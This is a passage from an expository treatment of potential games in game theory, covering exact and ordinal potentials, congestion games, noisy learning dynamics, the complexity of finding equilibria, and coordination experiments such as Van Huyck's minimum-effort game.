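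The agent who gains by deviating can differ from state to state. Suppose two firms with no costs both charge $5, and buyers go to the cheaper one. Each firm would gain by cutting its price to $4.90. If the first firm already charges $4.97, it has all the buyers and would lose by cutting to $4.90, while the second would gain. If the second firm charges $4.97 instead, only the first would gain from the cut. A relation built from these objections would follow the second firm's preferences at one state and the first firm's at a nearby state.

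Reny's survey combines several such conditions into a more general one, the "robust better-reply-correspondence property". In 2025, Crettez, Nessah and Tazdaït weakened this property further in an article whose title also begins *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*.

### Two agents who want to differ

The only fact these proofs use about each state is whether any other state beats it. A simple game shows that the rest of the relation can make little sense as a preference. In this game, two agents each get 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose the same.

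| Anti-coordination game | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

At (A, A), each agent would get 1 by switching to B alone, so U((B, B), (A, A)) = 1 + 1 = 2. The total payoff at (A, A) is 0, so (B, B) beats (A, A). By the same calculation, (A, A) beats (B, B). A strict preference cannot rank each of two states above the other, and both agents are indifferent between these two.

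The contradiction arises because the first 1 is the row agent's payoff at (B, A) and the second is the column agent's payoff at (A, B). These states cannot occur together, and neither is (B, B). The sum also favours the wrong alternative to (A, A). It gives 2 to (B, B), which would leave both agents with nothing, and only 1 to the equilibrium (A, B), because only the column agent switches.

The relation built from objectors does worse, because it does not rank (A, B) above (A, A) even though both agents prefer (A, B). Both agents object at (A, A), and B is the only better reply for each, so only (B, B) beats (A, A).

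Both relations still identify the equilibria, since no state beats (A, B) or (B, A). But neither is a coherent preference, even though this society has an obvious one. The agents always receive the same payoff, and ranking the states by that payoff ties (A, B) and (B, A) at the top and (A, A) and (B, B) at the bottom.

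## When does one utility function lie behind the relation?

When agents always receive the same payoff, as in the anti-coordination game, that payoff can serve as a utility function for the whole society. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent's best outcome is the other's worst, but there is still a single function over joint states whose change exactly equals what an agent gains or loses by changing its own choice. Monderer and Shapley (1996) called such a function a potential and defined several kinds, which differ in how closely the function must follow the agents' gains.

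### Matching the agents' gains

Let P be a function that assigns a number to every joint state. Take any state s, any agent i, and any state t that i can reach from s by changing its own strategy. The following conditions must hold for all such moves:

- P is an exact potential if uᵢ(t) − uᵢ(s) = P(t) − P(s).
- P is a weighted potential if uᵢ(t) − uᵢ(s) = wᵢ[P(t) − P(s)], where each agent has its own fixed positive weight wᵢ.
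- P is an ordinal potential if uᵢ(t) > uᵢ(s) exactly when P(t) > P(s).
- P is a generalized ordinal potential if P(t) > P(s) whenever uᵢ(t) > uᵢ(s).

A function that meets one of these definitions also meets all those below it. Ordinal and generalized ordinal potentials differ only when an agent is indifferent between s and t. An ordinal potential must then have the same value at both, but a generalized ordinal potential need not.

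We can build an exact potential P for the prisoner's dilemma by setting it to 0 at (cooperate, cooperate). An agent who defects from that state gains 3, so P is 3 at each state with a lone defector. The remaining cooperator then gains 1 by defecting, so P is 4 at (defect, defect).

| Potential of the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | 3 |
| Defect | 3 | 4 |

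Starting from another number would only add the same constant to every entry, because single moves connect all the states and fix the differences between them. The potential agrees with the improvement relation wherever that relation ranks two states, and it also ranks the two lone defections as equally good.

How can two agents in conflict share a function? Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, writes the payoffs of any game with an exact potential as

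uᵢ(s) = P(s) + Wᵢ(s₋ᵢ).

All agents share the same P, but each agent i has its own Wᵢ, which depends only on what the others choose. An agent can't affect its own Wᵢ, so only P matters to its choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, Wᵢ is 6 if the other agent cooperates and −3 if the other defects. When both agents go from cooperating to defecting, P rises by 4 and each agent's Wᵢ falls by 9, so each is 5 worse off.

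A game can have an exact potential even when the agents' interests are completely opposed. *Equilibria and Approximate Equilibria in Infinite Potential Games* (Voorneveld, 1996) gives an example from Norde and Tijs in which two agents name whole numbers i and j. The agent who names i receives i − j and the other receives j − i, so whatever one wins the other loses. The sum i + j is an exact potential, because an agent who raises their number by 1 raises both their own payoff and the sum by 1. The game has no equilibrium, since each agent can always do better by naming a higher number.

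An exact potential requires a common unit of utility. If we double the column agent's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, the agents' gains from their own moves between (cooperate, cooperate) and (defect, defect) total 3 + 2 = 5 when the row agent defects first and 6 + 1 = 7 when the column agent does. No function can rise by both amounts. The function in the table is still a weighted potential, with weight 1 for the row agent and 2 for the column agent. Doubling one agent's utilities doesn't change its preferences, so weighted potentials are the more natural notion when the agents are different people.

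### Giving every agent the potential

If P is an ordinal potential and we replace every agent's utility function with P, a move benefits the agent who makes it exactly when it did in the original game. The two games therefore have the same arrows and the same equilibria, as *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (2026) also notes. The same is true for exact and weighted potentials, because both are ordinal potentials.

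With a generalized ordinal potential, every equilibrium of the new game is still an equilibrium of the old one, because an agent that cannot raise P at some state cannot raise its own utility there either. The converse can fail. In Voorneveld's example, both agents always get 0, so every state is an equilibrium and every function is a generalized ordinal potential, including functions with a single peak.

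A finite game with any of these potentials has at least one equilibrium, because some joint state maximizes P and no agent can raise P from there.

Exact and weighted potentials also preserve the mixed equilibria, in which agents randomise. When the others randomise, agent i's expected gain from a switch is the average of its gains against each combination of their choices. If P is an exact potential, each of those gains equals the change in P, so the averages are equal. If P is a weighted potential, the averages differ only by the positive factor wᵢ, so the same strategies remain best.

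Ordinal potentials preserve only the sign of each gain, and the signs don't determine the average gain. Raising the payoff at (B, B) in the coordination game from 1 to 1.1 changed the mixed equilibrium but none of the arrows. The original shared payoff is therefore an ordinal potential for the changed game, but it gives the wrong mixed equilibrium.

### A test with four moves

Monderer and Shapley showed that one can test for an exact potential by looking at two agents at a time. Agent i switches strategies, then agent j does, then i switches back, and then j switches back, while everyone else stays put. An exact potential exists if and only if the movers' gains sum to zero around every such loop.

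In the prisoner's dilemma, the row agent gains 3 by defecting, and the column agent then gains 1 by defecting. The row agent loses 1 by returning to cooperation, and the column agent loses 3 by doing the same. These changes sum to zero. In matching pennies, each move in one direction around the four outcomes gains the moving agent 2, so the sum is 8 and there is no exact potential.

The test requires that j's switch change i's gain from switching by the same amount as i's switch changes j's gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains an agent 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so each agent's defection lowers the other's gain from defecting by 2.

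One direction of the proof is immediate. If a potential exists, the gains around a loop are changes in P, and P ends where it began. For the other direction, we need to show that longer loops also sum to zero:

1. Take any closed loop of single-agent moves. If i moves and then j moves, swap the order of the two moves. The old and new routes form a four-step loop, so the swap leaves the total unchanged.
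2. Keep swapping until all of the first agent's moves come first, then all of the second agent's, and so on.
3. Each agent now makes its moves while the others stand still, and finishes with the strategy it started with. Its gains sum to zero, and so does the whole loop.

The movers' gains therefore add up to the same total along any two routes between the same states. We can pick a starting state, give P any value there, and define P at every other state by adding the movers' gains along any route from the start.

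*On Characterizations of Potential and Ordinal Potential Games* (Arefizadeh, Nedić and Dasarathy, 2024) gives a formula for this construction. The agents switch from s to t one after another, and P(t) − P(s) is the sum of each agent's gain when it switches. Nikaido and Isoda's sum also adds one gain per agent, but calculates all of them from the same starting state. For the move from (A, A) to (B, B) in the anti-coordination game, their sum counts two gains of 1. If the agents switch in turn, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1 by joining it at B. P is therefore the same at both states, and the contradiction from the previous section disappears.

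Sandholm gives a different test, which splits the whole payoff table of an n-agent game into 2ⁿ component games, one for each set of "active" agents. Only the active agents' choices affect the payoffs in a component. An exact potential exists if and only if the active agents have identical payoffs in every component, and adding up these shared payoffs gives a potential. In the prisoner's dilemma, the component with only the row agent active gives that agent −1 for cooperating and +1 for defecting, and the component with only the column agent active gives the column agent the same payoffs. When both are active, each gets −½ if their choices match and +½ if they differ. The sums are −2.5 for (cooperate, cooperate), 0.5 when only one agent defects, and 1.5 for (defect, defect), which is the table above with 2.5 subtracted from every entry.

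### When choices vary continuously

If each agent picks a number xᵢ from an interval and payoffs change smoothly, very small moves take the place of switches. The derivative ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ is agent i's marginal gain, the rate at which its payoff rises as it increases its own number. Ewerhart (2017), in *Ordinal Potentials in Smooth Games*, restates Monderer and Shapley's result for this case. An exact potential exists if and only if

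∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = ∂²uⱼ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

for every pair of agents at every state. These cross-derivatives measure how fast one agent's marginal gain changes as the other agent's number increases, so the condition is the four-step test on a very small scale.

If P exists, its derivative with respect to xᵢ equals ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ, so both sides of the condition equal ∂²P/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. To prove the converse, we again define P by adding up gains along a path, this time with an integral. We need to show that every path between the same two points gives the same total. Around a tiny rectangle with sides a and b, the movers' gains sum to roughly ab times the difference between the two cross-derivatives, and the condition makes that difference zero. We can fill the region between two paths with such rectangles. As the rectangles shrink, their total error vanishes, so the two paths give the same total.

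Suppose u₁ = xy − x² and u₂ = 3xy − y². The cross-derivatives are 1 and 3, so no exact potential exists. If we divide the second agent's utility by 3, both cross-derivatives equal 1. The function xy − x² − y²/3 is therefore a weighted potential with weights 1 and 3.

Arefizadeh and colleagues cover agents who choose several numbers at once, such as a firm that sets a price and a quality level. The cross-derivatives must then match for every pair of numbers chosen by different agents.

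### When only the direction counts

We can test for a generalized ordinal potential without adding up gains. *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* (Milchtaich, 2026) gives a short proof that a finite game has one if and only if it has no improvement cycle, meaning a chain of arrows that returns to its starting point. A cycle rules out a potential because P would have to rise at every step and still return to its original value. If there are no cycles, let P(s) be minus the number of arrows in the longest chain that starts at s. Whenever an arrow leads from s to t, the longest chain from s is at least one arrow longer than the longest from t, so P(t) > P(s).

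In the prisoner's dilemma, this formula gives −2 for (cooperate, cooperate), −1 for each lone defection and 0 for (defect, defect). In the coordination game, it gives 0 for both equilibria and −1 for both mismatches. The shared payoff, which ranks (A, A) above (B, B), is also an ordinal potential for the coordination game. A function that is 3 at (B, B), 2 at (A, A) and 0 elsewhere is another.

An ordinal potential turns the incomplete improvement relation into a complete preference, but some of the added comparisons may be arbitrary. An exact potential fixes these comparisons, because the sizes of the gains put (A, A) exactly 1 above (B, B). That difference may or may not help to predict where the society settles.

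The test must be stricter when a move can leave the mover's payoff unchanged. A weak improvement cycle is a loop of single-agent moves in which no mover loses and at least one gains. *A Characterization of Ordinal Potential Games* (Voorneveld and Norde, 1996) proves that a game with countably many states has an ordinal potential if and only if it has no such cycle. The following game has a generalized ordinal potential but no ordinal one.

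| A game with one tie | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| B | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

From (A, A), the row agent gains 1 by moving to (B, A). The column agent then gains 1 by moving to (B, B), and the row agent gains 2 by moving to (A, B), where the chain of arrows ends. Assigning 0, 1, 2 and 3 to these four states in order gives a generalized ordinal potential. But the game has no ordinal potential. The column agent is indifferent between (A, B) and (A, A), so an ordinal potential would need the same value at both, but it would also have to increase with each of the three moves from (A, A) to (A, B). The earlier game in which one agent was indifferent and the other wanted to match has no ordinal potential for the same reason.

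Some games have improvement cycles but also ways out of them. Milchtaich defines a weak potential as a function that, at every state other than an equilibrium, rises along at least one improving move. A finite game has one if and only if each state has a chain of improving moves leading to an equilibrium. Minus the length of the shortest such chain is then a weak potential. In Biggar and Shames's game, agents who make only their best moves can circle forever, but other improving moves lead to the equilibrium, so the game has a weak potential. A weak potential doesn't summarise the agents' preferences, because they may gain from moves that lower it.

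### A preference without a utility function

When there are uncountably many states, ruling out weak improvement cycles isn't enough, and Voorneveld and Norde also need a condition on how the states are ordered. A small game shows why. Two agents each name a number from 0 to 1. An agent gets 0 if its number is lower than the other's, and otherwise gets 1 plus the difference between the two.

One complete and transitive ranking agrees with every gain and tie in this game. It ranks states first by the higher of the two numbers named, where larger is better. If those are equal, a state in which the agents name the same number ranks above one in which they don't. For example, if the other agent names 0.4, naming any number below 0.4 gives a payoff of 0 and leaves the higher number at 0.4. Naming 0.4 gives a payoff of 1 and creates a match, and naming a number above 0.4 gives a payoff of more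 than 1 and raises the higher number.

No ordinal potential can represent this ranking. For every r above 0, the state (r, r) must have a higher value than (r, 0), since the second agent gains by matching. If q is larger than r, the first agent gains by moving from (r, r) to (q, r), and the second agent is indifferent between (q, r) and (q, 0), so (q, 0) must have a higher value than (r, r). There must therefore be a separate gap on the number line for every r, which is impossible for the same reason as for the agent who used the vertical coordinate only to break ties. The game does have a generalized ordinal potential, the sum of the two numbers, because every profitable move raises one of them. But the sum gives different values to some states that the agents' ties make equally good.

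Norde and Patrone (2001) avoided the difficulty in *A potential approach for ordinal games* by replacing the function with a preorder, a transitive relation that may leave states unranked. The absence of weak improvement cycles is then enough, however many states there are. Let t be at least as good as s if there is a chain of moves from s to t in which no agent loses by its own move. This relation is transitive because two chains can be joined end to end. If an agent gains by moving from s to t, then t is strictly better than s, because a chain back from t to s would complete a weak improvement cycle.

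Any preorder extends to a complete one that keeps all its strict comparisons and ties. So a society can have a preference relation in the full economic sense even when no utility function represents it. *Ordinal Games* also drops the assumption that individual agents have utility functions. It finds that a best-response potential, which follows agents' best replies instead of all their improvements, exists exactly when the game has no best-response cycle.

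Even when a potential function exists, it can be less well behaved than the agents' utilities. In another of Voorneveld's examples, two agents choose x and y between 0 and 1. Away from (0, 0), let

P(x, y) = xy/(x² + y²)³, u₁ = y⁵P and u₂ = x⁵P,

and let all three be 0 at (0, 0). Both utilities are continuous. P is an ordinal potential because the first agent can't change the factor y⁵, and the second can't change x⁵. Starting at (1, 1), the agents can take turns halving their numbers and gain every time, while P grows without limit. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), where P is lower than at every state with both numbers above 0. Voorneveld proved that no ordinal potential for this game is continuous or has a highest value.

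### Ordinal potentials in smooth games

Checking a continuum of states for cycles is hard, so a test based on derivatives would be useful. Monderer and Shapley knew of none for ordinal potentials. Ewerhart found conditions that must hold at any equilibrium where no agent is at the edge of its range if an ordinal potential exists. The same conditions are necessary for a generalized ordinal potential.

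If one utility function lies behind the relation, the cross-derivatives of any two agents can't have opposite signs. Suppose they did, so that the first agent, who chooses x, wants to move in the same direction as the second, who chooses y, while the second wants to move in the opposite direction to the first. Marginal gains are zero at an equilibrium, so in a small enough square centered on it, the cross-derivatives determine who gains from a move. When y is high, the first agent gains by raising x. The second then gains by lowering y, the first by lowering x, and the second by raising y, which completes an improvement cycle.

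Contests for a prize are one of Ewerhart's applications. Suppose two agents buy x and y lottery tickets at $1 each, and each agent's chance of winning is its share of the tickets. If the prize is worth V dollars to both and both buy some tickets, an ordinal potential exists:

P(x, y) = xy[V/(x + y) − 1].

This is the first agent's expected payoff times y, and also the second agent's times x. If the prize is instead worth $900 to the first agent and $450 to the second, they buy 200 and 100 tickets in equilibrium. There, the first agent would want to buy more if the second bought slightly more, but the second would want to buy fewer if the first bought slightly more. The cross-derivatives of their payoffs therefore have opposite signs, so no ordinal potential exists.

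With three or more agents, the sizes of the cross-derivatives matter too. Write cᵢⱼ for the rate at which agent i's marginal gain changes as agent j's number increases. If none of these rates is zero at the equilibrium, three agents must satisfy

c₁₂c₂₃c₃₁ = c₁₃c₃₂c₂₁.

This is the condition for positive weights to make the cross-derivatives equal at that point. An ordinal potential only has to match the signs of the agents' gains, but in a smooth game this forces the derivatives near an equilibrium to resemble those of a weighted potential game.

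The requirement that the rates be nonzero cannot be dropped. If u₁ = −(x + y)² and u₂ = −(x + y)⁶, both agents rank the states identically, so an ordinal potential exists. But at x + y = 0 the cross-derivatives are −2 and 0, and no positive weights make them equal. Ewerhart's conditions are necessary but not, in general, sufficient. The published version, *Ordinal potentials in smooth games*, identifies two classes of economic games in which they are also sufficient.

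### How special are exact potentials?

A game with n agents and m strategies each has n × mⁿ payoffs, which we can vary independently. To describe a game with an exact potential, we choose a value of P for each of the mⁿ states and a value of Wᵢ for each agent and each combination of the others' strategies. Adding a constant to P and subtracting it from every Wᵢ changes no payoffs, so one of these choices is redundant. The dimension of the set of such games is therefore

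mⁿ + n × mⁿ⁻¹ − 1.

For two agents with two strategies each, this gives 7 dimensions out of 8. The missing dimension corresponds to the one loop whose gains must sum to zero. For three agents with ten strategies each, it gives 1,299 out of 3,000, so the payoffs must satisfy 1,701 independent equations. In both cases, a game with all its payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of having an exact potential.

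Ordinal potentials are much less fragile than exact ones. If we raise the row agent's payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 9 to 9.01, the prisoner's dilemma no longer has an exact potential, but all the arrows stay the same, so the old function is still an ordinal potential.

### Sharing resources

Exact potentials arise when agents share resources and care only about how crowded each one is. In a congestion game, each agent picks one or more resources from a list of allowed combinations. The cost of using a resource depends only on the number of users and is the same for all of them. Rosenthal proved in 1973 that every such game has an equilibrium, using a function that is an exact potential in Monderer and Shapley's sense.

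Suppose three people each need one of two printers. The wait at the fast printer is 2, 4 or 6 minutes with one, two or three users. At the slow one, it is 5, 10 or 15 minutes. For each printer, Rosenthal's function adds the wait with one user, the wait with two, and so on up to the current number of users, then adds the two results. The total is 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 if everyone uses the fast printer, and 2 + 4 + 5 = 11 if one person moves to the slow one. That person waits 5 minutes instead of 6, so their wait and the function both fall by 1.

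This works for any congestion game. An agent who leaves a resource with k users no longer bears the cost of using it with k users, which is the last term in that resource's sum in Rosenthal's function. An agent who joins a resource adds the next term to that resource's sum and bears exactly that cost. Since agents want lower costs, the potential is minus Rosenthal's function.

Here the function can also be read as the total time the agents would wait if they arrived one at a time and each one's wait were fixed at the moment of arrival. With two people at the fast printer and one at the slow one, the function is 11, but the actual waits are 4, 4 and 5 minutes, a total of 13.

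The argument fails if costs depend on who the users are. If one person prints posters and another prints single pages, replacing one with the other changes the wait even though the number of users stays the same.

Monderer and Shapley also proved that every finite game with an exact potential has the same form as some congestion game. Their proof uses two sets of made-up resources, whose payoffs add up to those of the original game. The first set has one resource for each joint state s, which gives every agent P(s) when all of them use it, and this happens only in state s. The second set has one resource for each agent i and each combination s₋ᵢ of the others' strategies. It gives agent i the payoff Wᵢ(s₋ᵢ) when i is its only user, which happens only when the others play s₋ᵢ. Even the prisoner's dilemma needs eight resources, none of which has to correspond to anything the two agents actually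 share.

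## Which state does the society settle in when several are stable?

In the coordination game, a single decision maker would choose (A, A), where the potential has its higher peak of 2. Agents who move one at a time, and only when they gain, may stop at the lower peak of 1 at (B, B). From (A, B), they end at (B, B) if the row agent moves first and at (A, A) if the column agent does. To predict which peak a society will reach, we need a theory of how its agents move.

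### Agents who make mistakes

Suppose agents sometimes choose badly, but make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Under a rule called log-linear choice, one randomly selected agent revises its strategy in each round while the others stay put. It picks each option with probability proportional to

exp(utility of the option / η),

where the positive number η is the noise. When η is large, the agent chooses almost at random, and when η is close to 0, it nearly always picks a best reply. With noise of 0.5, an agent revising at (B, B) gives weight e² ≈ 7.4 to staying and 1 to switching, so it switches about 12% of the time. At (A, A), staying has weight e⁴ ≈ 54.6, and the agent switches less than 2% of the time.

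The society now never settles permanently in one state, but in the long run it spends a fixed share of its time in each. If the game has an exact potential P, the share for state s is proportional to exp(P(s)/η). *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024) credits this result to a 1993 paper by the economist Lawrence Blume.

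To see why it holds, suppose states s and t differ only in agent i's strategy. Agent i has the same options at both, so the chances of moving from s to t and from t to s are in the ratio exp(uᵢ(t)/η) to exp(uᵢ(s)/η). Because uᵢ(t) − uᵢ(s) = P(t) − P(s), this is also the ratio of exp(P(t)/η) to exp(P(s)/η). If the society's time in t and its time in s are in that ratio, it moves from s to t as often as it moves back. This is true of every such pair, so the share of time spent in each state stays constant. Mistakes let the society reach any state from any other, so it approaches these shares wherever it starts.

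For the coordination game, the formula gives the shares below. The last column is the average number of rounds the society takes to move from (B, B) to (A, A).

| Noise | Time at (A, A) | Time at (B, B) | Time mismatched | Rounds from (B, B) to (A, A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 22% | 17% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 12% | 3% | 18 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% | 112 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | about 44,000 |

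A single decision maker with utility function P who chose directly among the four joint states, using the same rule and the same noise, would choose each state exactly as often as the society visits it. An observer could not tell the two apart from these frequencies alone, but could from the order of the states, because the society never changes more than one agent's strategy in a round.

The result also applies when agents disagree about which equilibrium is better. In an example from Maddux and colleagues, the row agent gets 5 at (A, A) and 1 at (B, B), while the column agent gets 2 at (A, A) and 4 at (B, B). The potential is 4 at (A, A) and 2 at (B, B), so with noise of 0.5 the society spends 98% of its time at (A, A), the equilibrium the row agent prefers.

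### What the formula assumes

The potential must be exact, because an agent's chance of making a mistake depends on how much payoff the agent would lose by it. One of the coordination game's ordinal potentials is highest at (B, B), the equilibrium that the society visits less often. In *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models*, Blume and Durlauf find that a related equilibrium, the Gibbs equilibrium, typically does not exist unless the agents are very similar.

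The agents must also be equally noisy. Doubling an agent's utilities has the same effect on its choices as halving its noise, so "equally noisy" is meaningful only if the agents share a unit of utility. With a weighted potential, the formula still holds if each agent's noise is proportional to its weight.

Finally, only one agent may revise at a time. If both agents in the coordination game revised in every round with noise of 0.5, they would often switch at the same time, from (A, B) to (B, A) and back. They would be mismatched 23% of the time instead of 3%, and at (A, A) 75% of the time instead of 85%.

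### How long the society takes

Lower noise makes the society more likely to be at the highest peak in the long run, but slower to get there. The society can leave (B, B) only if an agent makes a mistake that lowers its own payoff by 1, and such mistakes become very rare as the noise falls. With noise of 0.1, a society that starts at (B, B) could stay there for the entire time it is observed.

A large society needs low noise to spend most of its time in the best state, because it has so many inferior states. Suppose ten agents choose between A and B, and each gets 1 if all of them choose A and nothing otherwise. With noise of 0.25, the best state is far more likely than any other single state, but there are 1,023 others, so the society spends only 5% of its time in the best state. Reducing the noise to 0.1 raises this to 96%.

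Maddux and colleagues proved the first upper limit on the waiting time that holds for every finite game with an exact potential and at least four strategies per agent. After that time, the expected potential is within a chosen distance of its maximum. The limit grows exponentially with the number of agents. They argue that this is unavoidable in general, because a fast process would solve an NP-complete optimisation problem, a kind for which no fast method is known. If the agents are interchangeable, so that only the number choosing each option matters, the limit grows much more slowly.

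### Even a low peak can be hard to find

It can be hard for a society to reach any peak of the potential quickly, even one that isn't the highest. *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, 2004) showed this for congestion games, which always have an exact potential.

In a local search problem, the task is to find a candidate solution that no small change improves. The class PLS, for "polynomial local search", consists of the local search problems in which one can quickly calculate the value of any candidate and check whether a small change would improve it. Finding an equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class.

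The proof for general congestion games starts from a known hard problem, restated here in terms of people and teams. Each person joins one of two teams, and certain trios quarrel if all three members are on the same team. Each quarrel has its own weight. The task is to find an arrangement in which no single person can reduce the total weight of the quarrels by switching teams.

This becomes a congestion game if each trio has two resources, one for each team. A person who joins a team uses that team's resource for every trio they belong to. A resource costs nothing when one or two people use it, but when all three do, each bears the full cost of the trio's quarrel. When someone changes teams, their own cost therefore changes by exactly as much as the total cost of the quarrels. The equilibria are the arrangements we were looking for, so a fast way to find equilibria would also solve the original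 problem quickly.

Some of these games have states from which every sequence of improving moves to an equilibrium is exponentially long. According to *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2011), this can be true of almost all the states in such a game. Each move raises the potential, but the gains can be tiny.

The highest peak is quick to find, however, if everyone travels through a network from the same origin to the same destination. Fabrikant and colleagues replace each road with n parallel copies, where n is the number of travellers. Each copy carries at most one traveller, and the copies are assigned the road's delay with one user, two users and so on. The flow that minimises the sum of these delays uses each road's lowest-delay copies first, so its sum equals the minimum of Rosenthal's function. Existing methods find such flows quickly.

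Approximate equilibria are only sometimes easier to find. *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* gives a fast method under mild restrictions on the costs, but *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2023) reports that finding even approximate equilibria is PLS-complete in general. It also argues that the hard cases are "fragile" because they depend on very precisely chosen costs. *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (2020) shows that, even when agents can randomise, finding an equilibrium is as hard as finding a very precise stopping point for a process that repeatedly steps downhill on a smooth function.

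A single decision maker trying to improve the same function one feature at a time would face the same search, so these results do not distinguish a society from a single decision maker. However, they weaken any prediction that a large society will be at a peak, since it may still be moving toward one.

### Choosing an effort level

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) ran a well-known series of experiments on games with several equilibria. Each subject chose an effort level from 1 to 7. According to Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, the payoff in dollars for each round was

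0.2 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.1 × (own effort) + 0.6.

All seven states in which everyone chooses the same effort are equilibria. A player who exerts more effort than the others pays for it without raising the minimum, and a player who exerts less loses more money from the lower minimum than they save on effort. Everyone earns $1.30 if all choose 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1.

The game has an exact potential equal to 0.2 times the lowest effort minus 0.1 times the sum of all efforts. It includes the benefit of a higher minimum only once but includes everyone's costs. With 15 subjects, the potential is −9.1 when all choose 7 and −1.3 when all choose 1, so it is highest at the equilibrium that pays everyone least. If the subjects switch from 7 to 1 one at a time, the first loses $0.60 because the minimum falls, and each of the other 14 then gains $0.60 by following. If they switched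 back one at a time, the first 14 would lose money before the last one gained.

The subjects played in groups of 14 to 16, could not communicate, and learned the group's minimum after each round. In the first round, 31% chose 7 and only 2% chose 1. By the tenth and last round, over three-quarters chose 1. The experimenters then made effort free for several rounds, which moves the highest peak to 7. In those rounds, 96% of subjects ended up choosing 7. When the cost returned, effort collapsed again, even in groups that had just coordinated on 7. Devetag and Ortmann, in *When and Why?*, list several later experiments with 6 to 14 subjects that reproduced the original collapse.

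Monderer and Shapley noticed that the potential's highest peak matched these results, but said this might be a coincidence. The match calls for caution partly because the original experiment did not test the prediction near the point where it changes. *An experimental study of costly coordination* (Goeree and Holt, 2005) measures the cost of effort, c, as a fraction of what each agent gains when the minimum effort rises by one unit. In a group of n agents, the highest peak is at the greatest effort if n × c is below 1 and at the least effort if it is above 1. In the original experiment, n × c was either 0 or at least 7.

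### Testing the threshold

Goeree and Holt therefore ran experiments on both sides of the threshold. In each of ten rounds, students were paired at random and each chose an effort from 110 to 170. The cost was 1/4 in three sessions and 3/4 in three others, so n × c was 0.5 or 1.5. At both costs, the best reply is to match the other person's effort, so the equilibria and the arrows are the same. Average efforts started near the middle of the range and then separated. In the last three rounds, they were 159 at the low cost and 126 at the high cost.

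Changing the group size to three gave a similar result. Effort rose in the session with a cost of 1/10 (n × c = 0.3) and fell in the session with a cost of 1/2 (n × c = 1.5), as the potential predicts. The prediction also fits Knez and Camerer's earlier finding that, at a cost of 1/2, coordination worsens most when a group grows from two people to three, which raises n × c from exactly 1 to 1.5.

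The highest peak predicts the direction of change better than it predicts the final effort, since the pairs did not reach 110 or 170. Goeree and Holt added noise to the model and estimated its size from the pairs. The predicted averages were then 154 and 126, close to the observed 159 and 126. They used the same noise level to predict the results for groups of three, which is a fairer test because those results played no part in the estimate. The model predicted 154 at the low cost and 129 at the high cost. The high-cost group ended close to its prediction, but the low-cost group became stuck at the top of the range after seven rounds.

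Crawford had already proposed a different explanation for such results, based on evolution and learning rather than the potential, in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (1991). In his 1997 model, subjects start with different guesses about one another and adjust towards the minimum they have just seen. The lowest of 15 varied choices is usually well below the average, so a large group drifts downwards. As the subjects learn to predict one another, their differences shrink and the group settles at an equilibrium that depends partly on chance events in the early rounds.

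Some evidence suggests that history and beliefs also affect which equilibrium a society settles in. At the original cost of 1/2, the potential of a two-person game is equal at all seven equilibria. Randomly matched pairs showed little or no trend, as one might expect from a flat potential, but pairs who stayed together coordinated on 7. Devetag and Ortmann also describe an experiment with more rounds and proportionally smaller payoffs in each. Dividing every payoff by the same number does not change which equilibrium has the highest potential, yet these groups coordinated more successfully.

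An auction had an even larger effect in a related game, where payoffs depended on the median effort of nine people. Without an auction, all six groups settled in inefficient equilibria. When 18 people bid for the nine places before each round, all eight groups reached the best equilibrium within five rounds. The price of a place doesn't depend on the effort the buyer then chooses, so it doesn't change what a player would gain by switching to a different effort. But a high bid suggests that the bidder expects the group to reach a good equilibrium.

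### Small doubts about payoffs

So far, agents' mistakes have singled out the highest peak. Slight uncertainty about the payoffs also singles it out, even when agents choose carefully. In Yildiz's example, two agents each decide whether to invest. If both invest, each gets θ. An agent who invests alone gets θ − 1, and one who does not invest gets 0. When θ is between 0 and 1, both investing and neither investing are equilibria. The potential is θ when both invest and 1 − θ when neither does, so the higher peak is both investing if θ is above 1/2 and neither investing if θ is below 1/2.

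Now suppose each agent sees θ with a small private error. An agent who sees a value clearly above 1 invests whatever the other does. One who sees a value just below 1 thinks there is roughly an even chance that the other saw a higher value and will invest. This agent also invests, because the expected payoff is at least about 1 − 1/2, which is positive. The same reasoning applies to successively lower values, down to 1/2. A similar argument starts from values below 0, where staying out is always better, and works up to 1/2. The only remaining equilibrium is for agents to invest when they see a value above 1/2 and stay out when they see one below it. At almost every value of θ, the small errors therefore eliminate the equilibrium at the lower peak.

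The highest peak can survive such doubts for a more general reason. Suppose the agents initially agree on how likely each set of payoffs is, and each plans what to do for every signal it might receive. If the game has an exact potential for every set of payoffs, the average potential is an exact potential for the choice of plans, so plans that maximise it are an equilibrium. If one set of payoffs is almost certain, these plans must nearly always lead to its highest peak, because missing it often would lower the average potential by more than the unlikely cases could raise it. A lower peak is not guaranteed to survive in this way.

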